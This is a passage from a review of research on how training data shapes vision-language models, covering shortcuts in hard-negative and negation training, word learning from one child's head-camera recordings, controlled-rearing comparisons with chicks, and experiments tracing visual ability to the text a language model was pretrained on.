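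These modest gains may also involve a shortcut. A language model wrote the hard positives and simple rules produced the hard negatives, so a model could partly tell them apart by fluency. Producing both in the same way would be better. The gains also didn't carry over well between kinds of change. After training only on replaced words, the model scored 59.0% on replaced words but 55.6% on swaps, lower than the model trained on both kinds of hard negative without hard positives. A general ability to judge whether a change affects the meaning should help with both.

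### Negation

The clearest example of a shortcut comes from negation. Hsieh and colleagues trained a version of NegCLIP on hard negatives made by adding "no" or "not" to correct captions. On a test made in the same way, accuracy rose from 61% to 99.5%, slightly above the human score. On SugarCrepe's three tests, which contain no such captions, accuracy rose or fell by at most half a point.

In both the training data and the test, every edited caption with an added "no" or "not" was wrong. The model could get nearly everything right by rejecting captions with these words, without understanding them. A model that did this would presumably reject "a dog with no collar" for a picture of a dog without a collar. Hsieh and colleagues left negation out of SugarCrepe because they saw no way to remove this cue from such edits.

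A useful training set for negation therefore needs true captions that contain negation. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with 79,000 examples in 18 variants, covering photographs, videos and medical images, and found that models often performed at chance level. They then trained CLIP models further on millions of synthetic captions with negation. Recall on searches with negated descriptions rose by 10%, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions with negated captions rose by 28%.

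This is better evidence of learning than the 99.5%, because a model can't succeed by rejecting every caption with "no" in it. But the model could still learn which objects the synthetic captions tend to describe as absent. To rule this out, researchers could test the same caption on matched images. "A beach with no people" should score higher for an empty beach than for a crowded one, and "a beach with people" should score higher for the crowded one. Each caption is then right for one image and wrong for the other, so a model can't succeed using the wording alone.

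### Captions that repeat text in the image

Captions can also teach a model to rely too much on text in images. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), Lin, He and colleagues found that about half the images in LAION-2B contain text, and that the captions often repeat it. If the caption for a book cover is the book's title, CLIP can match the two by reading the title and ignoring the rest of the picture.

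"Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text" tested whether captions that repeat the text visible in images cause CLIP to rely on that text. It compared models trained on parts of LAION selected by how much the captions repeated the text in the images. Models trained on captions with a lot of repeated text relied heavily on visible text and learned less useful representations of images in general.

However, selecting captions also selects images. A set whose captions often repeat text in the image probably has more posters, product photographs and book covers, and the difference in either captions or images could affect how well a model recognises animals or furniture. Rewriting the captions while keeping the same images would separate these effects. Whether reading counts as a shortcut also depends on the test. Reading a shop's sign is a shortcut if the task is to identify what the shop sells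 and the answer is on the sign, but it is the intended ability if the task is to read the sign.

### Choosing captions whose words matter

A more recent experiment changes neither the captions nor the loss. Go, Lee and Choi (2026), in *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, looked for captions in which several phrases contribute to the match with the image. They replaced the main word of one phrase at a time with a meaningless word of the same length in tokens. If $s(I,T)$ is an existing CLIP model's similarity between image $I$ and caption $T$, and $\tilde T_j$ is the caption with phrase $j$ changed, the effect of the phrase is

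$$\Delta_j = s(I,T) - s(I,\tilde T_j).$$

They averaged this over the phrases in each caption. Starting from 2.2 million pairs in CC3M, they removed the 30% with the lowest overall similarity, then kept the pairs with the highest averages until they had half of the original dataset. They compared models trained on this half with models trained on all the data, a random half, and the half with the highest overall similarity. They used the same architecture, starting weights and training settings for every model, and trained each with two seeds.

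Training on the selected half gave 58.5% on SugarCrepe, compared with 57.8% for all the data, 57.6% for the random half and 58.0% for the half with the highest similarity. The standard deviations were as large as 0.45 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The largest gain that Go and colleagues emphasise for ordinary CLIP training is on the relation part of another benchmark, VL-CheckList, where accuracy rose from 37.7% with all the data to 39.6% with the selected half. But the random half reached 39.2%, so about three-quarters of the gain appeared without any selection by phrase.

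Training NegCLIP on the selected half raised the same relation score from 37.7% to 41.6%, a larger gain, but the only comparison was with the full dataset. A comparison with a random half is needed here too. If the benchmark was scored in its usual way, as a choice between two captions, all of these relation scores are also below the 50% that a model ignoring relations would be expected to get by guessing. That makes it hard to call the increase an improvement in understanding relations.

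Go and colleagues are fairly cautious about their results. They call the effects moderate, recommend more seeds and don't claim that $\Delta_j$ shows whether a phrase correctly describes the image. The experiment's main strength is its controls, because comparing only with the full dataset would have made the method look considerably better than it was.

### When an ability is present but the answers don't show it

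A low score can also be misleading, because a model may have the information that a test requires but fail to use it in its answers. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that CLIP's image and text vectors each keep information about which adjective belongs to which object, but that CLIP loses it when it compares the two. If so, training on hard negatives might improve the comparison without teaching either encoder anything new about word order.

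Multimodal language models provide a clearer case. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024), Zhang, Unell and colleagues found that models such as LLaVA were much worse than CLIP at naming the object in a picture, even though many of them use CLIP's image encoder. They considered how the models produce answers, their training objective and their training data as possible causes, and found that the data was the main one.

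The models' activations still contained the information needed to classify the images. A linear probe could recover it, although the models' answers often didn't reflect it. Their accuracy on a class was strongly related to how often that class appeared in their training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained them on enough classification data, the models matched good image classifiers. Adding such data also improved results by 11.8% on ImageWikiQA, whose questions require both recognising an object and knowing something about it.

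The probe shows that these models could already distinguish the classes, but not that they had connected each class with its name. The probe is trained on labelled examples of every class, and those labels supply a connection that the model may lack. For example, if a model's activations clearly separate spaniels from terriers, a probe trained on labelled dogs will tell them apart even if the model has never connected either group with its name. The extra data may therefore have taught the model the names, rather than only how to phrase an answer.

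Several controls can help separate these possibilities:

- **Run the same probe before and after adding the data.** If the answers improve but the probe does not, the model probably learned to use information it already had. If both improve, the data probably changed the information itself. The probe also needs a control task like Hewitt and Liang's.
- **Freeze the image encoder.** Any improvement must then come from the later parts of the model, though this still doesn't show whether they learned the names of objects or only a way of answering.
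- **Leave some classes out of the added data.** Training on questions about cats and cars could teach a model what kind of answer to give. If it then also names spaniels correctly, it probably knew the name already. If it improves only on cats and cars, it probably needed to learn each name.
- **Add data with the same format but no new information about the tested classes.** If this helps as much as the full data, the original problem was mainly one of format.

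The same controls would help with word order. Researchers could train a probe to tell from CLIP's text vector whether the cat or the door is open, and run it on CLIP before and after CLIP is trained on hard negatives. The test should use nouns and adjectives that are new to the probe, so that it can't rely on remembered pairs. If the probe succeeds with the original CLIP, the encoder already kept the information, and better scores after training would mean that CLIP had learned to use it when comparing captions with images. The new scores should also hold up on natural-sounding hard negatives and on hard positives. Otherwise, there may be no improvement in ability that needs explaining.

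## Restricted data: what is sufficient, necessary or merely helpful

Even when a better score reflects a real ability, it doesn't show how much the ability depended on the data. If a model learns the word "ball" from recordings of one child's daily life, those recordings were enough for that model. Separate experiments are needed to show that a model needs such recordings, or that it learns more easily from them than from captioned photographs.

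### Three conclusions and how to test them

Let a learner $L$ be a model together with its starting weights, loss and training schedule, and let $m(L,D)$ be its average test score after training on data $D$. An ability $A$ counts as learned if this score reaches a threshold $t$.

| Conclusion | Experiment that supports it | Experiment that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ suffices for $A$ in learner $L$ | $L$ trains on $D$ alone and reaches $t$ | $L$ trains on $D$ alone with many seeds and stays below $t$ |
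| $A$ cannot be learned without $D$ | Many different learners train on varied data without $D$, and all stay below $t$ | One learner trains without $D$ and reaches $t$ |
| $D$ makes $A$ easier to learn | $L$ scores higher, or reaches $t$ sooner, with $D$ than with the same amount of other data | A precise comparison of this kind shows no gain |

A success proves only that the data is sufficient for the learner in the experiment, since a model with another loss or other starting weights might learn nothing from the same data. If one model fails without $D$, another architecture or longer training might still succeed, so no finite set of failures can prove that $A$ requires $D$.

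Researchers often mean only that a particular learner needs $D$ when the rest of its data stays the same. A removal experiment can support that claim, but the answer depends on how well the learner must perform. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiment, for example, CLIP needed sketches, paintings and other renditions in its training data to classify such images well, but it could still recognise some of them without that data.

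### Learning words from one child's recordings

Psychologists disagree about what children need to learn their first words. Some think children can get started by tracking which words and objects occur together. Others think they also need built-in assumptions, for example that different words have different meanings, or social skills, such as working out what a speaker is referring to.

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested how much the simpler explanation could account for. They used 61 hours of head-camera video from one of the three children in the SAYCam dataset, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and provided 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

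Their model, CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning), learns much as CLIP does, by giving similar vectors to frames and utterances that occur together. Its image encoder had already learned from the same child's video, without labels. Its text encoder averages one vector per word, so it ignores word order.

In the main test, the model gets a word and four frames from the child's recordings, and must pick the frame that shows what the word names. The test covers 22 concepts, and random guessing would score 25%. A second test uses 64 concepts and photographs of single objects on a white background. The table gives accuracy in percent.

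| Model | Child's frames | Photographs of objects |
|---|---:|---:|
| CVCL | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| CVCL, shuffled pairs | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| CVCL, random image encoder | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| CLIP | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Linear probe on the image encoder | 81.6 | 90.7 |

In the shuffled version, Vong and colleagues kept all the frames and utterances but paired them at random. Accuracy fell to about chance, so this learner needed the real pairing. Another learner could conceivably learn without it, for example by using the fact that cars and roads occur together in both speech and pictures.

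The probe shows that the image encoder could separate the 22 concepts better than CVCL could name them. The probe had thousands of labelled frames to learn from, but even with 1% of those labels it reached 65.9%. From this comparison, Vong and colleagues estimate that one labelled example is worth at least seven examples from natural speech. Speech can also be misleading. The child mostly heard "hand" while playing with sand, so CVCL associated the word with sand.

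Despite its far larger training set, CLIP beat CVCL by only 5 points on the child's frames. But some of those frames are ambiguous, and CLIP also does badly on concepts such as "floor" and "hand", so its score may reflect the limits of the test. On the photographs, CLIP was 65 points ahead. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models don't need as much input as they get to make meaningful generalisations. The results support this for common objects in familiar surroundings, but much less for new pictures, where CVCL got more than half the trials right for only 16 of the 64 concepts.

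The experiment is strong evidence that simple associative learning can link some words to objects without built-in assumptions about word meaning. This refutes the claim that every learner needs such assumptions to get started. Vong and colleagues accept that children might still use them, and say only that they aren't essential for making real progress from one child's experience.

### What the model had that a child does not

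CVCL learned from still frames and written transcripts, while children hear continuous speech and have to find the words in it. The model also couldn't act or ask for anything. But its data helped it in other ways, because the child chose where to look and what to pick up, and the adults responded. The recordings therefore reflect some of the attention and social skills that the model lacks. Vong and colleagues point out most of these differences.

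CVCL also went through its data up to 400 times in shuffled order, whereas a child lives through each day once. According to Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that this difference rules out any conclusions about human cognition.

Jiang and colleagues, who include Lake, responded with an experiment on the same child's recordings. When CVCL processed the frames and utterances once, in the order they occurred, it scored 27.5%, close to chance. Letting it revisit stored examples raised this to 36.4%. Their model, BabyCL, also learns from the images alone and divides the video into events of about three minutes. It reached 43.4%, compared with 57.3% for CVCL with repeated, shuffled training.

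The 27.5% came from one learner, and a different learner did considerably better, so the first result is weak evidence that such a model can't be trained on experience in its natural order.

The experiment is only a partly convincing reply to Bowers, though, because BabyCL can store the equivalent of 60% of the video stream and returns to stored examples several times. When Jiang and colleagues cut the storage to 12%, BabyCL's best accuracy fell from 45.0% to 38.5%, barely above the 37.5% for CVCL with revisiting. They have shown that the model doesn't need all its data shuffled in advance, but not that it can learn well from seeing each moment once.

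### Other children and larger collections

One child's recordings might be unusually easy to learn from. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, therefore transcribed about 500 hours of SAYCam automatically and trained separate models for all three children. On 41 concepts, the models scored about 51%, 49% and 43%, where guessing would score 25%.

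They also checked whether the original model had benefited from training on the same videos that supplied its test frames. A model trained on other videos of that child scored 57.1%, and one trained on the original videos with automatic transcripts scored 56.9%. The result evidently doesn't depend on training on the same moments, although the new videos probably show much of the same home and many of the same toys.

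After watching the recordings of the child with the lowest score, Vong and Lake suspected that the speech caused the low score, because the parents often talked to each other about things that were out of view. Comparing three children can't test this, because their recordings differ in many other ways.

Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, tested the idea by removing data. They used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children in BabyView, a newer head-camera collection. Gemini, Google's multimodal model, labelled only 10% of the frame–utterance pairs as having speech that referred to something visible. Training on those pairs alone gave 88.8% accuracy on a four-choice test with photographs of 60 objects, compared with 81.6% for training on all the data. Removing those pairs sharply lowered accuracy, while removing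 the same number of other pairs, matched for utterance length and how often nouns occurred, slightly raised it.

This is good evidence because the matched removal rules out the smaller dataset as the cause of the drop. For this learner and test, the pairs in which speech matched the picture carried most of the useful information, and the rest were unnecessary. But training on all the data did bring the similarities between the model's word vectors closer to human judgements of how related words are.

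These scores don't show that children's experience is sufficient, because both rely on an image encoder trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. The 88.8% score also relies on Gemini to pick out the useful moments, which a child would have to do alone. Models with encoders trained only on BabyView did far worse, though still better than chance given enough data. Those encoders could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the difficulty was probably in linking words to objects in cluttered scenes.

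Frank and colleagues found that a child and a model can reach the same score in quite different ways, which is another reason for caution in drawing conclusions about how children learn. By the age of one, children have had more hours of experience than the models, yet they recognise few of the tested words. They improve rapidly during their second year, while the models improve more gradually as the amount of data grows.

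### Models that answer in sentences

Researchers have also trained small multimodal language models on infant recordings, with mixed results. *BabyVLM* (Wang, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) trained BabyLLaVA, a small relative of LLaVA, from scratch on SAYCam. BabyLLaVA scored 42.0% on the 22-concept test, compared with 60.9% for CVCL, so data that is sufficient for one model may not be sufficient for another.

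They then had GPT-4o rewrite captions from web datasets in the style of speech to a two-year-old, and added pairs whose images resembled SAYCam's. BabyLLaVA's score rose to 53.6% with this data and to 51.6% with the same number of random web pairs, so the random pairs produced about four-fifths of the gain. CVCL got slightly worse with either addition. On a test of two-word phrases such as "wash cup", however, the child-directed data helped both models more than the random data did.

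*BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a successor, uses more of SAYCam and ten tasks adapted from a set of developmental tests for young children. After pretraining on the recordings, the model trained on about 113,000 examples of the tasks themselves. It averaged 63.9%, compared with 31.8% for guessing and 93.0% for adults.

It is unclear how much of this came from the recordings. The model did no better than about chance on two tasks left out of the practice examples, though they resembled tasks it had practised. It also scored only 32.4% on picture vocabulary, where guessing gives 25%. Training the same model on the practice examples without the recordings would show what the recordings contributed.

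Results on BabyView also vary with the learner and the test. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP-like and LLaVA-like models on an earlier release with 863 hours of video. Both did little better than chance on a benchmark of nouns, adjectives and grammar. The same kinds of model came close to the original CLIP when trained on a similar amount of data with curated captions. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how closely the words match the images, which fits Frank and colleagues' removal experiment. But they also suggest that better learning methods might solve the problem, which is a more cautious conclusion than calling the recordings insufficient.

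### Giving different learners the same experience

Controlled rearing means giving a model and an animal, or several models, exactly the same restricted experience. Unlike a training-data experiment, it keeps the data fixed and changes the learner. If one learner succeeds and another fails, the difference must come from the learners.

Lin and colleagues set up a competition that does this for models. Every entrant must use the same 863 hours of BabyView recordings and no other data, even for the starting weights. If many varied entries failed, that would be much better evidence that the recordings are insufficient than one failure would be.

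Researchers can restrict a chick's experience in this way, though not a child's. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that chicks can move about on their first day and need no parental care, so researchers can control everything they see from the start. Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with two display walls. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one, turning through a limited range of views. The chicks still learned to recognise it from new viewpoints.

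*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) used a virtual copy of the chamber to give models similar input. A simulated agent moved through it and recorded the training images. Separate models were trained on each of four versions, with two objects and two ranges of views. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) applied the approach to vision transformers, using a single object that turned through 60°. These models learned without labels from how the images changed over time, and they too could recognise the object from new views.

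The chicks recognised an object from new angles without having seen many objects, so seeing many isn't necessary. Transformers trained on similar images could do this too, so it doesn't require a chick's evolved brain either. This doesn't show that chicks and transformers learn in the same way.

The chick's and the model's experiences also don't match exactly. A real chick decides where to walk and look, and its path may differ from the simulated agent's. If researchers use a linear probe to test which object a model recognises, the probe's labels also provide information that the chick never had.

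No comparable experiment exists for Vong and colleagues' result. CVCL trained on about 1% of what the child experienced, so the child's better knowledge of words could come from more data, better learning, or both.

### Deleting the examples of one combination

Language models allow a clearer test of necessity, because researchers can search their training text for a construction and delete it. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before an adjective, a number and a plural noun. They trained models on a modest amount of text without any such phrases, and the models still learned the construction.

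These models therefore did not need examples of the construction. Misra and Mahowald also found that related constructions, such as "a few days", helped. The models had to learn from the remaining text that "a" can sometimes precede a plural expression, and phrases like these provide some evidence of that.

A multimodal experiment could delete dog sketches from the training data instead of the construction, while at first keeping sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Researchers could then remove each of these in turn to see which ones help, and remove the same number of unrelated images as a control.

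Finding every dog sketch is harder than finding a phrase, because a sketch's caption may say only "my weekend project". Researchers would need to search both captions and images, and delete a pair if either one matches. Requiring both to match, as Udandarao and colleagues did when counting concepts, would leave too many dog sketches in the data.

For a model such as LLaVA, the deletion must also cover every stage of training. Removing dog sketches from the instruction data isn't enough if the image encoder was trained on thousands of them as part of CLIP. Researchers must also remove dog sketches from the images they use to choose the best version of the model, and remove captions written by another model that was trained on dog sketches. If the claim is that LLaVA never learned about dog sketches from any source, they must also search the language model's training text, which may describe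 how people draw dogs.

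## Tracing visual ability to training on text

A written description of how people draw dogs could help a multimodal language model recognise a drawing of a dog. Less directly, practice with mathematics might make a model better at counting objects in a photograph, and almost any training on language helps a model understand the question it is asked. To test such effects, researchers train several language models, each on different text, connect each one to an image encoder, and give them all the same visual training.

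### Why an ability may not have a single source

Suppose a model goes through text training and then visual training, and researchers can include or leave out some data of interest at each stage. Let $m_{11}$ be its score with both kinds of data, $m_{10}$ its score with only the text data, $m_{01}$ with only the visual data, and $m_{00}$ with neither. The text data adds $m_{11}-m_{01}$ points if the visual data is there and $m_{10}-m_{00}$ points if it isn't. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

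$$I = m_{11} - m_{10} - m_{01} + m_{00}.$$

In an invented example, a model scores 25% with neither kind of data, 27% with the text alone, 30% with the visual data alone and 45% with both. Removing the text data from the full model lowers its score by 15 points, and removing the visual data lowers it by 18. These losses add up to 33 points, but the full model is 20 points better than the model with neither. The 13-point difference is the interaction between the two kinds of data, which both losses include.

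The text data adds 15 points for models with this visual training. The ability can't be divided into 15 points from the text and the rest from the visual training, because most of the gain needs both. An experiment that changes only the text can't show this dependence, since it measures the effect of text under one course of visual training.

### Sixteen kinds of text and one course of visual training

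In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for what they call visual priors. These are knowledge or abilities that a language model picks up from text alone and that later make it better at visual tasks or quicker to learn them. They trained sixteen 3-billion-parameter language models, each on 30 billion tokens from a different source. The sources included code, mathematics, academic writing, law, literature, food, the arts and general web pages.

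All sixteen models then went through the same visual training, in two stages like LLaVA's. The researchers used a million image–caption pairs for the first stage and 3.5 million instructions for the second, about 2 million with images and 1.5 million with text only. They tested the trained models on 16 benchmarks in four groups.

| Group | What the questions test | Main ability, according to Han and colleagues |
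|---|---|---|
| General | Recognising things and everyday knowledge about them | Perception |
| OCR and charts | Reading text and charts in images | Perception |
| Knowledge | Science and mathematics with pictures | Reasoning |
| Vision-centric | Counting, spatial relations, depth and visual puzzles | Reasoning |

The best models on the vision-centric group all scored above 42%. Some had trained on code, mathematics or academic writing, and others on text about food or the arts. The model trained on web pages did best on the general group and on OCR and charts.

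The visual training was the same, so a difference larger than chance must come from the text. It is less clear which property of the text is responsible, because code and cookery writing differ in vocabulary, format and repetition as well as in subject. A model trained only on code may also have learned less ordinary English, and so may understand the questions less well.

### Mixing reasoning text with visual description

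Han and colleagues therefore sorted the text by content. They pooled about 300 billion tokens from all the sources and used a 32-billion-parameter language model to label each 1,024-token segment. The labels covered three kinds of reasoning (code, mathematics and science) and three kinds of visual description (objects and scenes, their properties, and their spatial relations). A segment could get several labels.

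For each category, they trained five models on 30 billion tokens each, with that category making up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the text and the rest drawn in proportion from the other data. Visual scores rose as the share of reasoning text increased to about 75%, then levelled off. A small share of visual description helped, but further increases added little.

They then tried 30 combinations with 50–85% reasoning text and 5–30% visual description. The best, with about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description, scored 32.7% on average, and the worst scored 30.7%. They used one seed throughout, so the exact proportions of the best mixture are uncertain.

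The "reasoning text" in this experiment mostly comes from a few sources, so the labels need careful interpretation. This table shows the percentage of segments from six of the sources that received each kind of label.

| Source | Reasoning | Visual description |
|---|---:|---:|
| Code | 97.3 | 3.7 |
| Mathematics | 92.9 | 8.0 |
| Academic writing | 83.3 | 5.3 |
| Web pages | 10.0 | 26.9 |
| Literature | 9.1 | 33.5 |
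| Encyclopedia | 3.4 | 12.4 |

Nearly all code counts as reasoning text, presumably including long lists of settings that involve little reasoning. Raising the share of reasoning text therefore also adds more symbols, nested structure and strict formatting, any of which could be what helps. One could test this by shuffling the steps inside solutions and programs, which would keep the vocabulary and most of the formatting but destroy the reasoning. If the shuffled text helped as much, the cause would be something other than reasoning.

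The labels for visual description have a different weakness. The instructions called for categories that represent a segment's "significant content", so a page of a novel that mentions a red coat in passing might get no visual label. Training data with "0% visual description" probably still contained a good deal about what things look like. The experiment shows that adding more text *about* appearances soon stops helping, but it doesn't show how little visual description a model needs.

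Because the dataset's size was fixed, the results also depend on what the added text replaced. Reasoning text may look so useful partly because much of the remaining pool was less useful for these tests.

### Changing the encoder and the visual examples

Han and colleagues tested whether the benefit of reasoning text depended on one particular image encoder, in which case calling it a property of the language model would be misleading. They paired language models trained on different shares of reasoning text with three encoders. MetaCLIP, their usual encoder, learned from image–caption pairs, as CLIP did, while DINOv2 and MAE learned from images without captions.

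Scores on the groups classed as reasoning rose with the share of reasoning text in nearly the same way for all three encoders, while trends on the perception groups differed by encoder. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the experiment varied both the text mix and the encoder, and the two interacted little on the reasoning groups. It also shows that the benefit doesn't require an encoder that has learned from captions.

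The researchers then varied the visual training. A 7-billion-parameter multimodal model sorted 5 million image–text examples into perception (1.8 million), reasoning (0.6 million) and other (2.6 million). They removed half or all of the perception and reasoning examples and kept the others. Removing perception examples caused the largest drops, mainly on OCR and charts and on the general group. Removing reasoning examples caused only small drops on the perception groups and modest ones on the reasoning groups.

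They conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from text pretraining, while perception depends more on visual training. But the comparison is uneven because removing all the perception examples takes away 36% of the image–text data, while removing all the reasoning examples takes away 12%. A fair test would remove the same number of perception examples in one run, reasoning examples in another, and randomly chosen examples in a third as a control.

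The sorting instructions were also odd, because they reserved the perception category for questions that require "visual speculation or interpretation" and put ordinary "visual analysis" under "other". Many simple questions about what is in a picture may therefore have stayed in the training data throughout.

Changes to different training stages also have no common unit of comparison. Raising the share of reasoning text from 0 to 75% is a drastic change to pretraining, while deleting 0.6 million examples is a mild change to visual training. If the first has a larger effect on visual reasoning, that may only be because it was a larger change.

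### Are perception and reasoning separate?

Han and colleagues go further and argue that the visual prior has at least two parts, one for perception and one for reasoning. Part of their evidence is a set of correlations across 105 models with 3 billion parameters from their experiments. They ranked the models by their scores on each group of benchmarks and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties,

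$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The correlation between two rankings is 1 if they agree perfectly and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.37 between the general group and the OCR and charts group, and 0.33 between the knowledge and vision-centric groups. Correlations between groups from different pairs were very weak or slightly negative.

These numbers are evidence against the idea that text improves a single visual ability that all the benchmarks measure equally well. If it did, scores on all four groups should have risen and fallen together. But one ranking accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other for the perception pair, and 11% for the reasoning pair (the squared correlations).

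Noise in the scores could explain some of the weakness. If each group's reliability $R$ is the share of its variation that would repeat in a second test of equally trained models, then approximately

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}.$$

With a reliability of 0.5 for both groups, a true correlation of 0.74 would be measured as 0.37. The same noise would weaken the correlations between perception and reasoning, so values near zero don't show that the two are independent. Some scores were low enough for this to matter. In the experiment on visual training, the full model scored 25.75% on the knowledge group, about what guessing gives on four-option questions, although not all of these benchmarks use that format.

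The choice of models is probably a bigger problem. Many of the 105 models differ mainly in how much reasoning text they were trained on, and more reasoning text leaves less room for web pages. If web pages help with reading signs and code helps with science questions, models good at one will tend to be worse at the other. The correlation could then be zero or negative even if both improvements used the same ability inside the model. If the models had differed mainly in size, scores on all four groups would probably have correlated strongly, since larger models tended to do better on all of them.

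Calling the vision-centric group a test of reasoning is debatable too, because it includes counting objects and judging depth, which many people would call perception. Han and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the division is a simplification and that the boundary isn't always clear.

The results with three encoders are better evidence for a division than the correlations, because the researchers changed the text and saw different effects on the two pairs of groups. But their largest experiment is evidence against one. They trained two language models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, one with a mixture chosen for language tasks (about 33% reasoning text) and the other with a balanced mixture (about 52%). If reasoning text mainly improves visual reasoning, the balanced model should have gained most over the other on the reasoning groups. It gained 2.7 points on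 the general group and 2.1 on OCR and charts, but only 0.7 on knowledge and 0.3 on the vision-centric group.

This doesn't refute the two-part explanation, because there was only one run of each model and the mixtures differed in several ways. But a simpler explanation may fit better, which is that the balanced model was just a better language model. It also predicted ordinary text better, with a perplexity of 7.49 compared with 8.72.

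### What the authors offer as hypotheses

Han and colleagues present the existence of two priors as a finding, but three further claims as hypotheses. The first is that varied text mostly helps with small and medium-sized objects. They built a test of 1,861 images in which the model chooses which of four things is present. The model trained on web pages did best, especially when the object filled less than 60% of the picture. They suggest that web text names a wider range of things, including small details. If so, the advantage may be partly due to vocabulary, because a model that has never learned the word "fireplace" can't choose it, even if it can distinguish fireplaces from other objects.

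Han and colleagues' second hypothesis is that reasoning learned from text works equally well on visual problems. To test it, they asked models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code reasoning rose from 0 to 100%, the share of explanations judged logically sound rose from 4.5% to 9.5%, and their average length grew from about 8 to 53. They call this strong support, but more than 90% of the explanations still failed. They accept that the greater length may partly reflect a style learned from code. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the reasoning prior "universally applicable to visual reasoning", which is a much stronger claim than the hypothesis and goes well beyond the evidence.

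The remaining hypothesis is that code and mathematics help because their structure resembles the structure of images. As the share of reasoning text rose, language models generally organised the same material more like vision models did, but this measured similarity fell when the share went from 75% to 100%. If the benefit were purely structural, the similarity should have kept rising. Han and colleagues suggest that models trained only on reasoning text lack the words to connect structure with visual concepts.

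### Answering without the image

Han and colleagues tested whether well-known models from 2025 would answer two questions from their object test without the pictures. Most of the models named an option, and one response described seeing an urban street with buildings and trees. Two questions are too few to measure how accurate such guesses are, but the responses show that a confident answer is not evidence that a model has used an image.

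They also added a "blind" phase for their two larger models, training them on the questions and answers without the images before the usual visual training. The table shows how many percentage points this added to or took from the models' scores on the ordinary tests, which include images.

| Model | General | Knowledge | OCR and charts | Vision-centric | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Language mixture | +1.24 | +1.95 | −0.72 | +0.70 | +0.88 |
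| Balanced mixture | +1.31 | +2.23 | −1.03 | +0.73 | +0.92 |

Practice without images raised the overall score by about 0.9 points. Replacing the language mixture with the balanced one had raised it by 1.3, so an improvement of this size needn't mean that a model sees better. The gains were largest on knowledge questions, and scores fell on OCR and charts, where the answer is usually in the picture. Han and colleagues suggest that the models learned the answer format and learned to use what they knew from text as a shortcut. The practice also adds training, so a control should include the same amount of training on unrelated text instructions.

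The same test would help to interpret the experiments on text mixtures. For each language model, researchers could measure the score with images and without them, and calculate

$$V = m_{\text{with image}} - m_{\text{without image}}.$$

If more code raised both scores by 3 points, $V$ would stay the same, and the code would probably have improved guessing. If $V$ rose, the model would be benefiting more from the pictures. This would not show that it extracts more visual information from them, since better processing of the question can also help it use the same information.

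The first abstract of *Learning to See Before Seeing* said that language models can sometimes perform visual tasks without having seen an image. The conference version's abstract limits the claim to "symbolic visual generation tasks", such as writing code that draws a scene. A model can do that from verbal and geometric knowledge, without having to recognise anything in a picture.

### Training on text and images together

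In the experiments so far, models were always trained on text first. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Language Modeling* that starting from a finished language model makes it hard to tell what multimodal training contributes. They trained models on text and images together, starting from random weights except for a frozen image encoder from earlier work. The models learned to predict text and to generate images.

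One model was pretrained on 520 billion text tokens, and another on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video, image–text pairs and videos labelled with actions. Both were then trained to answer questions about images. The model with multimodal pretraining did better with several types of image encoder, so adding visual training after text pretraining was not enough to match including visual data from the start. But the multimodal model had also trained on twice as many tokens, and the comparison doesn't show how well a model would have done with the same amount of extra text instead. The text-only model got a short additional warm-up to connect it to the encoder, but this makes up for very little of the difference in tokens.

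In another experiment, Tong and colleagues kept the total training data fixed at 100 billion tokens. They trained one model only on visual questions and answers, and others on 20 billion tokens of that data plus 80 billion tokens of text, video or image–text pairs. All the models trained on a mixture did better. Text evidently helped, in line with Han and colleagues, but so did video without any text. At least part of the benefit may come from variety, or from repeating the question data less, rather than from anything particular to language.

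*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) studied more closely how much text helps. It kept the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added between 0 and 200 billion tokens of web text, so that text made up 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the total. After further training on visual questions, scores in all four benchmark groups improved with each increase in text. Image generation improved too.

Adding text this way also makes training up to five times longer. In a separate set of experiments, the researchers kept the total at a trillion tokens and split the non-text tokens equally between understanding images and generating them.

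| Share of text (%) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of understanding data (%) | 45 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Average visual score (%) | 32.7 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 38.1 | 37.0 | 35.8 |

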